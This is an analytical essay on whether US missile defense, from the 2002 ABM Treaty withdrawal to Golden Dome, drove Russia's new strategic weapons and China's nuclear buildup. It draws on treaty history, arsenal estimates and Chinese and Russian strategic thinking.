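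That later date counts against the claim that fear of SDI forced the Soviets to make concessions. When they gave way, Washington was cutting its commitment to the program and had realized that beam weapons were a long way off. If fear had been driving them, they should have become more stubborn as the threat receded, but they became more flexible. SDI certainly gave Reagan a bargaining chip, but he could have used it to win deep cuts only by agreeing to limit the program, which he refused to do at Reykjavik.

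## The 2002 withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, about ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, to build defenses against North Korea and other small states. Russia later presented a set of unusual nuclear weapons as its response. The episode is a hard test for the idea that missile defenses drive arms races, because Russia had thousands of warheads while the American system never had more than a few dozen interceptors.

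### From the Rumsfeld Commission to Bush's notice

In 1995 American intelligence agencies judged that no additional country would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states for at least 15 years. Many in Congress distrusted this estimate, and Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. In July 1998 the commission reported that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not learn of the decision for much of that time. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but the launch seemed to confirm the commission's warning. The danger was real, but North Korea did not test an ICBM until 2017, much later than many in Washington had expected.

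The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it American policy to deploy a defense against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible." The law also called for further negotiated cuts in Russia's nuclear forces, but it did not specify which aim took priority if the two conflicted.

President Clinton's plan would have started with 100 interceptors at one site and grown to 250 at two, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Costs and Technical Characteristics of Selected National Missile Defense Systems* (2002). The Pentagon said the larger version could stop several tens of missiles. The ABM Treaty banned defending the whole country, so Clinton needed Russia's consent to amend it, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after two of three intercept tests had failed, he left the decision whether to deploy the system to his successor, citing doubts about the technology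 and concern about how other countries might react.

President George W. Bush wanted a much wider program, with research on interceptors for every phase of a missile's flight, but Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited testing many of these options. On December 13, 2001, Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal, which took effect on June 13, 2002, according to the Arms Control Association.

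Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the treaty belonged to a past era in which two hostile powers kept thousands of weapons on alert. He said the September 11 attacks had made clear that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states." The attacks were a weak argument for missile defense, because the hijackers had not needed missiles. His point that the old hostility had ended was stronger, because if Russia was no longer an enemy, a treaty that kept each country exposed to the other's missiles was an odd basis for their relations.

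Putin replied on television the same day. In the statement published as *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal* (2001), he called the decision "mistaken" but said it posed no threat to Russia's security, because Russia had long had an effective way to overcome missile defenses. He also said he had refused repeated American proposals to leave the treaty together. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed and agreed with his assurance that the decision did not threaten Russia's security.

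Others in Moscow were less calm than Putin. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin*, the chief of the General Staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, warned of "a new spiral in the arms race." Putin had overruled his generals that autumn to support the American campaign against terrorism, so he had a political reason to play down the damage.

### The end of START II and the Moscow Treaty

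The withdrawal also ended START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned ICBMs with more than one warhead. Such missiles are tempting targets because one attacking warhead can destroy several. Russia would also have had to scrap all its SS-18s.

When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it made the treaty's entry into force depend on the ABM Treaty and on the US Senate approving 1997 agreements on how to apply that treaty. The Senate never approved them, so START II was already blocked when Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. On June 14, 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which left it free to keep its multiple-warhead ICBMs and build new ones.

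Both countries still wanted smaller arsenals. Bush had pledged to reduce American forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and Putin had proposed 1,500 to 2,200. In May 2002 they signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each side to come down to the American range by the end of 2012. Putin had asked for "irreversible and verifiable" cuts, but the treaty let each side store the warheads it removed and contained no inspection rules of its own.

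### Interceptors in Poland and Romania

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles from Iran. Putin offered instead to share a radar in Azerbaijan. Moscow quickly showed it did not expect the offer to lead anywhere, according to *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (Coalson and Schreck, 2018), an annotated transcript of a later address.

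President Obama canceled the plan in 2009 and chose smaller SM-3 interceptors on ships and at two land sites. The Romanian site opened in 2016 and the Polish site in 2024. Russia objected to these interceptors as well.

First, Russia feared that the interceptors could stop its ICBMs. This would be difficult because missiles flying from western Russia to the United States pass over the Arctic. An interceptor from Poland would have to chase them, and an SM-3 is much slower than an ICBM. The United States had planned a faster version that might have engaged some ICBMs, but canceled it in 2013. Russia's position barely changed, which suggests that it was not reacting mainly to that interceptor. The Navy's 2020 test of an improved SM-3 showed that the worry still had some basis.

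Russia's second concern was that the launchers, which resemble those on Navy ships, could fire cruise missiles at Russia. American officials said the land version lacked the necessary equipment. In August 2019, weeks after leaving the INF Treaty over a Russian cruise missile, the United States fired a cruise missile from a similar launcher on land. The test made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss, though it did not show that the launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles without changes.

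Each side blamed the other for the failure to reach a compromise. Putin said in 2018 that the United States had rejected every Russian proposal. In 2016 John Tefft, the American ambassador in Moscow, said the Russians had walked out of talks on confidence-building measures. Russia wanted a legally binding promise that the missile defense system would never be aimed at its forces. The United States refused to accept limits on a defense meant to counter Iran.

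### What Putin presented in 2018

On March 1, 2018, Putin told the Russian parliament that if Russia did nothing, American defenses would eventually make its nuclear forces worthless. He listed the interceptors in Alaska and California, the sites in Romania and Poland, and 35 American warships. He then showed videos of new weapons that he said could defeat any such system. Four of them are strategic weapons, and each avoids a different part of the defense.

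**Avangard** is a glider that an ICBM carries to high speed and then releases. It drops into the upper atmosphere, where GMD's kill vehicles cannot follow, and steers instead of coasting through space like an ordinary warhead. Its low path matters more than its speed. By the conversion Putin gave in the speech, the claimed Mach 20 is about 5.9 km per second, slower than an ordinary ICBM warhead. A ground radar can see an object at an altitude of 1,200 km from about 3,600 km away, but one at 50 km from only about 800 km, a distance the glider covers in little more than two minutes. Satellites would still detect the launch, and an interceptor that reached the missile while its engines burned would stop the glider too.

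Avangard descends from the Soviet Albatros project of the 1980s, and Putin said Russia first tested it in 2004. Russia declared the first Avangards operational in December 2019, mounted on old SS-19 missiles. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reports that nobody outside Russia has verified the weapon's claimed speed or its readiness for combat.

**Sarmat** is a liquid-fuel ICBM of more than 200 tonnes that will replace the SS-18. It can carry many warheads along with decoys, and Putin claimed that a short boost phase would make it harder to intercept. It is also meant to reach the United States over the South Pole, whereas most American warning radars and interceptors are placed to meet missiles from the north. A missile from Uzhur, the Siberian base due to receive the first ones, would fly about 9,500 km to the central United States over the Arctic, or about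 30,500 km by the southern route. The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026) quotes Putin's claim that the range exceeds 35,000 km, which would be enough for the southern route.

No known test has come close to that distance. The missile flew about 5,700 km in its successful test on May 12, 2026, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Russia had awarded the contract in 2011 and planned to deploy the missile in 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, the May flight was only the second confirmed full success, after one in April 2022, with at least three failures in between. *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024) notes that when one missile blew up at its launch site in September 2024, Russian authorities were already claiming that Sarmat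 was on combat duty.

Putin promised in May that the Sarmat missile would enter service by the end of the year. Satellite images taken in June suggest that crews may have lowered one section of a Sarmat into a silo at Uzhur, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026). Russia would still need six complete missiles for a working regiment, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* projects a total of 46.

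**Burevestnik** is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It flies too low for most radars to detect and has enough range to go around defended areas. The United States worked on a similar engine in the 1950s and early 1960s, then dropped it because ICBMs could do the job. Cole cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organization, which counted at least 13 Russian tests since 2016 with only two partial successes. An accident during a 2019 test killed five people.

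In October 2025 Russia reported that its Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, which Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua. That is an average of about 930 km per hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, so a fighter aircraft could shoot the missile down if it were detected. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported signs of preparations for a new test in August 2026.

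**Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets. Missile defenses cannot intercept it because it stays underwater. It is much slower than a missile and, at 100 km per hour, would need nearly three days to travel the roughly 7,000 km from the Barents Sea to New York. Soviet designers had proposed a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s, and Russian television revealed the current project in 2015, apparently by accident. Russia reported a test in October 2025. The next month Putin said that both Poseidon and Burevestnik were ready for deployment, but Cole found little independent evidence of either weapon's status.

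Putin also said that Kinzhal, a shorter-range air-launched missile, could overcome all existing defenses. Russia has since fired it at Ukraine many times, and Ukraine says it has shot some down. These reported interceptions are a reason to be careful with his claims about weapons that nobody has used.

### Did the withdrawal cause these weapons?

Putin introduced Russia's new weapons as a response to the 2002 American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and to the defenses that followed. The next day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called them "nothing else than Russia's response," according to Sputnik News' *Russia Not Going to Engage In Arms Race* (2018). Lamb and Grego largely agree, arguing that the withdrawal and the first American interceptors gave Russia a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that could evade a defense.

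Putin's statements are poor evidence on their own, because they changed with his politics. In 2001, when he wanted closer ties with the West, he said the withdrawal did not threaten Russia. In a 2018 speech, 17 days before an election, he warned that "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted." The United States had 44 GMD interceptors by then. The speech was also partly a show for voters. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* describes the sometimes cartoonish videos he showed, including one in which Sarmat's warheads appeared to fall on Florida.

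The designs of Burevestnik and Poseidon are stronger evidence that Russia was responding to missile defense. Against a country with no missile defense, an ICBM can do everything these weapons can do, and within an hour. A state would hardly put a reactor in a cruise missile, or wait three days for a torpedo to arrive, unless it doubted that its ICBMs would get through or at least wanted insurance in case they didn't. Both weapons are far too slow for a disarming first strike, which also fits Russia's claim that it wants them for retaliation.

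Sarmat fits this explanation less well, because the American withdrawal did more to remove a legal barrier to the missile than to create a military need for it. Russia's SS-18s are decades old and needed a successor whatever the United States did. And a planner who mainly feared interceptors in orbit would have chosen a smaller, faster-burning solid-fuel missile, which Russia already knew how to build. The legal barrier was START II, which would have banned a missile of Sarmat's size with multiple warheads. The withdrawal ended any remaining chance of that treaty taking effect.

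The Soviet origins of these weapons also complicate the Russian account. Putin insisted that none of them was a Soviet leftover, though he admitted using some older ideas. His own dates make that hard to believe of Avangard, since a system ready to fly in 2004 cannot have begun with a treaty withdrawal in 2002. Still, Albatros was presented as a way around Reagan's planned shield, so American missile defense was already an influence in the 1980s. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the design bureau that developed both gliders, had an obvious interest in continuing the work, and the end of the ABM Treaty gave it a good argument for more money.

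Kristensen and colleagues give several reasons for Russia's nuclear modernization: parity with the United States, national prestige, weak conventional forces, and a long-held belief that American missile defense could one day undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. These reasons reinforce one another. A weapon that no other country has adds to a country's prestige even if its military value is doubtful.

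The strongest objection to the Russian account is that the American missile defense is small. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* notes that the defense would not be effective against an arsenal like Russia's, but that Russia fears its combination with American nuclear and conventional strikes. As a test of that fear, the table starts with the roughly 1,600 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate Russia has on deployed land- and submarine-based missiles, and generously assumes that the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead and always destroys it. The second and third defense sizes in the table are Clinton's full plan and a version with a third site whose cost the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2002.

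| Share of Russian warheads surviving a first strike | Launched | Get through 44 interceptors | Get through 250 | Get through 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,600 | 1,589 | 1,538 | 1,507 |
| 10% | 160 | 149 | 98 | 67 |
| 5% | 80 | 69 | 18 | 0 |
| 2% | 32 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The existing shield makes little difference unless a first strike destroys nearly all of Russia's warheads. Even if only 2 percent survive, 21 get through. The larger shields could matter after an extremely successful first strike, and in 2002 Russia could not know that the United States would stop at 44 interceptors. When a weapon takes 15 years or more to develop, planners have to design it for the defenses they expect by then. This makes the Russian response easier to understand, though Putin was wrong to suggest in 2018 that the defenses then being built could intercept all of Russia's missiles.

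The withdrawal therefore probably helped these weapons, especially Avangard and the two nuclear-powered ones, get funding and priority. It does not explain where the ideas for them came from, and Russia would have needed a new heavy or medium ICBM anyway.

### New START and its expiry

Russia's deployed warheads fell in number after 2002, when they should have risen if American defenses were driving Russia to enlarge its arsenal. In December 2001, the month Bush gave notice of withdrawal, Russia declared about 5,500 strategic warheads under the 1991 START treaty. In 2010 it signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 under the new treaty's counting rules, and by September 2022 it declared 1,549.

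Russia could have defeated a small missile defense by loading stored warheads onto missiles that had room for them, which would have been much simpler than building a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But it accepted a treaty that prevented this, even as the United States was expanding its defenses. That is good evidence that Russian leaders did not expect to lose their deterrent soon. It is weaker evidence that they did not care about missile defense, because Russia was retiring worn-out Soviet missiles and so had reason to want the United States to cut its forces too. Russia also declared when it signed that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its deterrent.

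New START covered Sarmat, and it covered Avangard because an ICBM carries it. Its definitions did not include a nuclear-powered torpedo or a ground-launched cruise missile, so Russia could develop both without breaking the limits and might hope to trade them away in a later treaty.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The US State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended. It expired in February 2026, and the United States rejected the offer, with one official calling the treaty a "bad deal."

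Russia has indicated that it will keep to the limits for now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, including those at bomber bases that the treaty counted differently, and about 810 in storage. Loading all the stored warheads would raise the deployed force by about 45 percent. Crews could arm the bombers within hours or days and the submarines within months, but changing the number of warheads on every ICBM could take several years.

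## Missile defense and the growth of China's arsenal

Forty-four interceptors hardly matter to Russia, which has about 1,600 warheads on its long-range missiles. China had far fewer for decades. Before the mid-2000s, only about 20 of its missiles could reach the American homeland, each with one warhead, according to Tong Zhao's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020). President Clinton's full plan for 250 interceptors could have engaged about 62 warheads, with four interceptors fired at each. Although the system was meant for North Korea, in theory it could have engaged every Chinese warhead able to reach the United States, even without an American first strike to reduce their number.

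### How much a first strike would have to destroy

A missile defense can stop the entire retaliation only if the first strike leaves no more warheads than the defense can engage. The table shows what share of each force an attacker would have to destroy, assuming that the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead and never misses. The figure of 45 comes from Glaser and Fetter's 2016 calculation and is somewhat more than China had in 2010. The figure of 409 is the number of warheads that *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) assigns to Chinese ICBMs.

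| Force | Warheads | Share to destroy with 44 interceptors | Share to destroy with 250 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China before the mid-2000s | 20 | 45% | None |
| China around 2010 | 45 | 76% | None |
| China in 2026 | 409 | 97% | 85% |
| Russia in 2026 | 1,600 | 99% | 96% |

If every interceptor hit its target, an attacker around 2010 could have left a quarter of China's missiles intact after a first strike and still had enough interceptors to stop them. Today it could leave only 3 percent. Perfect interception is a generous assumption, and Chinese decoys would make the real defense much weaker, but a cautious planner in Beijing might well start from these numbers.

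The table's figures also depend on China having time to arm its missiles. In peacetime it stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles. The Bulletin estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think an attack would probably follow a period of tension in which China could load the rest. They also think that tunnels spread across vast mountain areas make it impossible to destroy every missile.

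About 188 of the 409 warheads are for road-mobile missiles. If an American attack destroyed every silo missile and half the mobile ones, 94 warheads would remain, and 83 would get past a perfect defense of 44 interceptors. The same attack around 2010 would have left about 12 mobile missiles, and one warhead would have gotten through.

### Wu Riqiang and deterrence through uncertainty

China thought for years that a small and vulnerable force was enough. Wu Riqiang, a nuclear specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, explains this in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) with the idea of "first strike uncertainty," the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation. Wu contrasts it with assured retaliation, in which some weapons would survive even a surprise attack in peacetime. Wu asks how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, adapting the Cold War strategists' question of how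 much is enough.

Chinese leaders set a low standard for their nuclear force. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the nuclear program, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike," and in 1983 Deng Xiaoping called the weapons symbolic in the long run. China relied on hiding and moving its missiles. Wu finds that the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile. Chinese leaders were not confident of this ability until the mid-1980s, when their missile units could launch independently.

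*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modeled a nuclear exchange and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 or the United States in 2000 and 2010.

A small shield can do a lot of damage to a deterrent of this kind. If each of *N* missiles survives with probability *s*, and each survivor gets past the shield with probability *l*, the chance that at least one warhead arrives is

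1 − (1 − *sl*)^*N*

If each of 20 missiles has a 10 percent chance of surviving a first strike and there is no missile defense, the chance of retaliation is 88 percent, which should deter most attackers. If the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead and each interceptor has GMD's test success rate of 55 percent, *l*, the chance that a warhead gets through, is about 4 percent, and the chance of retaliation falls to 8 percent. Allowing a 20 percent chance that one flaw or decoy defeats every interceptor raises the chance of retaliation to about 24 percent, which is still a far weaker deterrent than 88 percent.

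This may be why Wu, in a 2019 remark quoted by Zhao, called American missile defense the biggest challenge to China's deterrent for the foreseeable future. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, had argued that a large and highly effective shield would give the United States a genuine first-strike capability, which it could use to coerce China. He did not think the United States had that capability then, and he rejected Lieber and Press's claim that it did because they assumed perfect American intelligence about where the targeted missiles were.

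Wu proposed a bargain. The United States would accept limits on missile defense and fast conventional strikes, adopt a no-first-use policy or a similar policy, and promise not to weaken China's deterrent. China would promise not to enlarge its stockpile and would reveal more about its forces. Neither government adopted the proposal, and China's stockpile has since more than doubled. Although Wu proposed these limits, he judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical skill, according to a talk summary published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2019).

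### Tong Zhao and the gap in perceptions

Washington says its homeland defenses are meant to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran. Zhao, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Beijing suspects the United States of a long-term plan to intercept whatever missiles China could still fire after an American first strike. He considers the fear genuine and widely shared, from military experts up to President Xi Jinping. American restraint has not dispelled it, because Chinese analysts cannot tell whether Washington has kept its defenses small by choice or because larger ones are too difficult and expensive to build.

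The United States has also avoided saying whether it accepts that China can retaliate. Glaser and Fetter quote Chinese experts who thought something must be seriously wrong if Washington could not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?"

Zhao also criticizes Chinese experts, finding that they rarely explain which of their missiles the shield threatens or in what kind of war, and that some of their claims are technically unsound. In the mid-1980s the United States had more than 23,000 nuclear weapons and China about 240, a ratio of nearly 100 to one. By 2020 the ratio had fallen to about 12 to one and roughly 116 Chinese missiles could reach America, yet Zhao notes that Chinese experts seemed no more confident than before. Better American sensors and more accurate missiles may explain part of this, but he thinks China may also have raised its standard for a good deterrent.

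The dispute over THAAD, a defense against shorter-range missiles, shows how hard it is to separate China's concerns about missile defense from one another. In 2016 the United States and South Korea decided to deploy the system in South Korea. Xi said such regional systems "severely harm" China's strategic security interests, and relations between Beijing and Seoul suffered badly.

THAAD's short-wavelength radar was more worrying than its interceptors, which could not stop a Chinese ICBM on its way to America. From South Korea, the radar might observe some Chinese missiles as they released their warheads and decoys, and so help GMD tell the two apart. The benefit may have been small, since similar American radars were already in Japan and many Chinese missiles would launch from far inland.

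Some Chinese analysts also feared that American missile defenses could monitor Chinese aircraft, and others saw THAAD as part of a "chain of missile defense" around China. Zhao points out that these worries need different remedies. Changing how a radar operates might reassure Chinese missile planners, but it would do little for officials who object to the American alliance system itself.

### Mobile missiles, silos and a flight around the world

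China's new forces address more than one threat. The table lists the Bulletin's figures for 2026 and adds the threat each system seems best suited to counter.

| System | Year deployed | Size in 2026 | Best suited to counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 2007 and 2018 | 104 launchers, 104 warheads | A first strike |
| DF-5B silo ICBM, up to five warheads | 2015 | 12 launchers, 60 warheads | Missile defense |
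| DF-26 mobile missile, range 4,000 km | 2016 | 300 launchers, 100 nuclear warheads | Opponents in a regional war |
| DF-41 mobile ICBM, up to three warheads | 2020 | 28 launchers, 84 warheads | A first strike and missile defense |
| JL-3 submarine missile | 2022 | 72 missiles, 72 warheads | A first strike |
| DF-31B ICBM in the new silo fields | 2023 | 320 silos, 150 warheads | A first strike, under some conditions |

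The DF-5B, a silo-based missile that carries multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), is China's clearest response to missile defense. MIRVs give the defender more targets to intercept for each missile that survives a first strike, but they also make each silo more tempting to attack. A planner worried only about surviving a first strike would have put the warheads on separate missiles. However, the DF-5 is large, and adding warheads to it may just have been a cheap way to expand the arsenal.

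Submarines are a safer place for missiles only if they are quiet and can get within range. China has six Jin-class submarines, and one estimate put the first of them at about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the missiles can reach only its northwest from northern Chinese waters.

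In 2021 independent researchers examining commercial satellite images found three large silo fields under construction in China's northern deserts, where work had begun in March 2020. The field at Yumen has 120 silos, the one at Hami has 110 and the one at Yulin has 90. China is also adding 30 silos for its liquid-fuel missiles, which brings the total to 350 new silos, more than the number of Russia's silo-based ICBMs. The Pentagon believes China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos in the three fields. Kristensen and colleagues have not seen missiles being loaded widely in satellite images, though they may have missed it.

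The silos alone would protect few missiles. If each American warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, as Lieber and Press estimated, firing two warheads at each of the 320 silos would leave about three intact. But the attack would use 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy, and some would hit empty silos. China could also fire its missiles before the warheads arrived. The Pentagon thinks China is moving toward launch on warning and had probably put five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025. Wu lists launch on warning among the ways to assure retaliation but calls it dangerous because of false alarms.

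China's July 2021 test of a fractional orbital bombardment system had more to do with avoiding defenses. Such a system puts a weapon on an orbital path and brings it down before it completes a full orbit. The one China tested released a hypersonic glider. According to the Pentagon, the weapon flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. Like Russia's Sarmat, it could approach the United States from the south, and the glider could maneuver at the end of its flight.

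An ordinary ICBM would arrive much sooner, so the detour makes most sense as a way around defenses. The detour could also give less warning of an attack on bombers or command posts, which would make it useful for more than retaliation.

### From 200 warheads to 620

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. Growth then seems to have slowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimated about 600 warheads in March 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 620 in July 2026. All these figures are estimates because China does not publish the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon and non-government estimates are also not fully independent. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

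The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there, China would have to add roughly 100 a year to its mid-2026 stockpile of 620. The Pentagon's last three annual reports have not included its earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile. China probably has enough weapons material for about 1,000 warheads but would need to produce more material to build many more.

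Past forecasts of China's arsenal are a reason for caution about current ones. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon eventually reported.

### Missile defense and the other explanations

In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) predicted part of this growth. They read Chinese military texts, including more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal, and interviewed experts, but not the missile force's own planners. They concluded that China would keep its strategy of retaliation and its no-first-use policy, but would add missiles and warheads able to reach the continental United States to make retaliation more certain. They attributed the pressure for this expansion to both American missile defenses and conventional long-range weapons.

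Those conventional weapons matter because the United States might use them against Chinese missiles without starting a nuclear war. The location of the silo fields is consistent with this concern, since they lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, also judged that China's modernization up to then aimed largely to help its forces survive.

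Missile defense is a weaker explanation for when China began building the silos. The United States already had its 44 interceptors when work began, and the Navy did not destroy an ICBM-class target until eight months later. But relations between the two countries had been worsening rapidly. By mid-2018 they were at their lowest point since the early 1970s, according to Chinese research that Zhao cites. The defenses in place in 2020 do not fully explain so large a project, though Chinese planners may have been preparing for a larger system, since the United States was exploring interceptors in orbit.

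A possible war over Taiwan better explains other parts of the buildup. The DF-26 cannot reach the continental United States, so GMD gives China no reason to build it. Its launchers have increased from 18 to 300 since 2018, and the Pentagon thinks it would suit a low-yield nuclear warhead. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two exercises in which a larger, more varied arsenal made China's forces more survivable and let the Chinese teams threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes. Defense Priorities (2022), a think tank that favors military restraint, sees the buildup as defensive, meant to keep the United States from using its nuclear advantage to coerce China over Taiwan. That motive overlaps with Wu's fear of a missile shield.

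Status probably matters as well. Zhao notes that every Chinese leader since Deng has linked nuclear forces to great-power standing, and Xi has called the missile force a "strategic underpinning" of that standing. China can also afford much more than it could in the 1980s. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2022) argues that China's ambitions and new capabilities together suggest its strategists have changed their minds about the uses of nuclear weapons. Jiang (2026) disagrees and writes that China still regards them mainly as political tools against nuclear war and blackmail.

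China's arsenal may have grown simply because the missile force wanted to expand. Zhao thinks widespread fear of American defenses makes it easy for advocates of new weapons to get funding, much as Soviet designers used Reagan's missile defense program to get theirs. But the missile force has not been free to set policy. Wu recounts that in 1989 the Central Military Commission, China's top military authority, formally criticized the force's leaders for circulating their own guidelines on nuclear strategy. Recent corruption, which reportedly left silo lids unable to open properly, suggests that officers misused the program's money, but it is little evidence of who chose the program's size.

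Missile defense and the danger of an American first strike therefore both appear to be causes of the growth in China's long-range force, but missile defense seems a poor explanation for the regional missiles. It is much harder to say how many of the new ICBM warheads are due to missile defense.

### What would separate the explanations

One test of whether missile defense is driving China's buildup is whether China stops when it has enough warheads to retaliate. Suppose it wants ten warheads to arrive after a first strike that destroys 90 percent of its force, and that the American shield stops every warhead it can engage. China would need 210 long-range warheads against 44 interceptors, about half what it has now, and 720 against 250 interceptors. If it planned for only 5 percent of its force to survive, it would need 420 and 1,440. The present force is therefore consistent with a very cautious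 response to the existing shield or a moderate response to a larger one. If China went well past 700 while the shield stayed small, status or a wish for more nuclear options would look like a more likely motive.

A change in American policy would better show how much missile defense drives China's buildup. If the United States accepted limits on its defenses and China kept building at the same rate, missile defense could hardly be the main reason. If China sped up as Golden Dome grew, that would support the missile defense explanation, unless relations were worsening for other reasons at the same time. The kinds of weapons China chose would then help identify the cause. Decoys, MIRVs and orbital weapons would suggest a response to missile defense, quieter submarines and more mobile launchers would suggest fear of an American first strike, and low-yield regional weapons would suggest a focus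 on Taiwan.

The best evidence would be Chinese planning documents showing when officials approved the silo program and how large an American missile defense planners assumed. Podvig was able to check Soviet claims about Reagan's program against Katayev's papers. No comparable Chinese archive is open, and the Chinese government has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist.

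## Golden Dome's aims, progress and critics

President Trump's order of January 27, 2025, began Golden Dome and proposed the larger American shield that some Chinese planners had expected. By late 2026, companies had tested parts of an orbital interceptor on the ground but had not begun flight tests. The program's director was describing a first stage much smaller than the system in the order, and Congress had not yet agreed on how to pay for it.

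### What the order requires

*The Iron Dome for America*, the White House order, sets out three aims for the United States: to deploy and maintain a new missile shield, to deter any foreign aerial attack and defend its citizens and critical infrastructure against one, and to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability." The third aim means ensuring that enough American nuclear weapons always survive an attack to retaliate.

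Trump gave the defense secretary 60 days to submit a design for defending against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries." The order names no countries, but American officials generally use the first two terms for Russia and China and the third for states such as North Korea and Iran. The design had to include tracking satellites and large numbers of orbital interceptors able to hit missiles in their boost phase. It also had to include shorter-range interceptors "postured to defeat a countervalue attack," meaning an attack on cities and people rather than military forces. The Pentagon also had to plan ways to defeat missiles before launch.

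The order does not explain how the United States would do that. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* interprets it as preempting or preventing an attack, including by cyber and electronic warfare. A president certain that a missile was about to be launched would want such tools, but they might also work against a missile whose owner had no plans to fire it, so a rival has to treat them as part of a possible first strike. Combined with interceptors to protect cities from the surviving missiles, these tools closely match what Russian and Chinese planners have long feared.

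A guaranteed second strike is easier to justify, because interceptors around silos and command posts could help provide it without weakening Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. However, Trump also asked for a prioritized list of places to defend against "a countervalue attack by nuclear adversaries," and cities would presumably rank high on it. He did not say whether the United States accepts that Russia and China will keep a secure second strike.

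### How Congress dropped the word "limited"

According to the order, American policy since 2002 had aimed only to stay ahead of threats from rogue states and of accidental or unauthorized launches. Before the order, Congress had already allowed for a broader defense. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 had called for a defense against "limited ballistic missile attack." According to Roll Call, the concern at the time was that a broader goal would lead to a needlessly expensive shield and confirm Russian and Chinese fears about their deterrents.

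In December 2016 Congress replaced this wording with a "robust layered missile defense system" against the "developing and increasingly complex ballistic missile threat," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Issues*. The new policy also covered allies and American forces abroad. Representative Trent Franks of Arizona, its main advocate in the House, hoped lasers in space would one day defeat any missile attack. He conceded that this was "a long ways off," the Los Angeles Times' *President Obama signs defense bill that could spur new space-based arms race* (2016) reported. Reif (2017), in *Congress Rewrites Missile Defense Policy*, called the vote a significant departure that allowed for defenses against more than Iran and North Korea.

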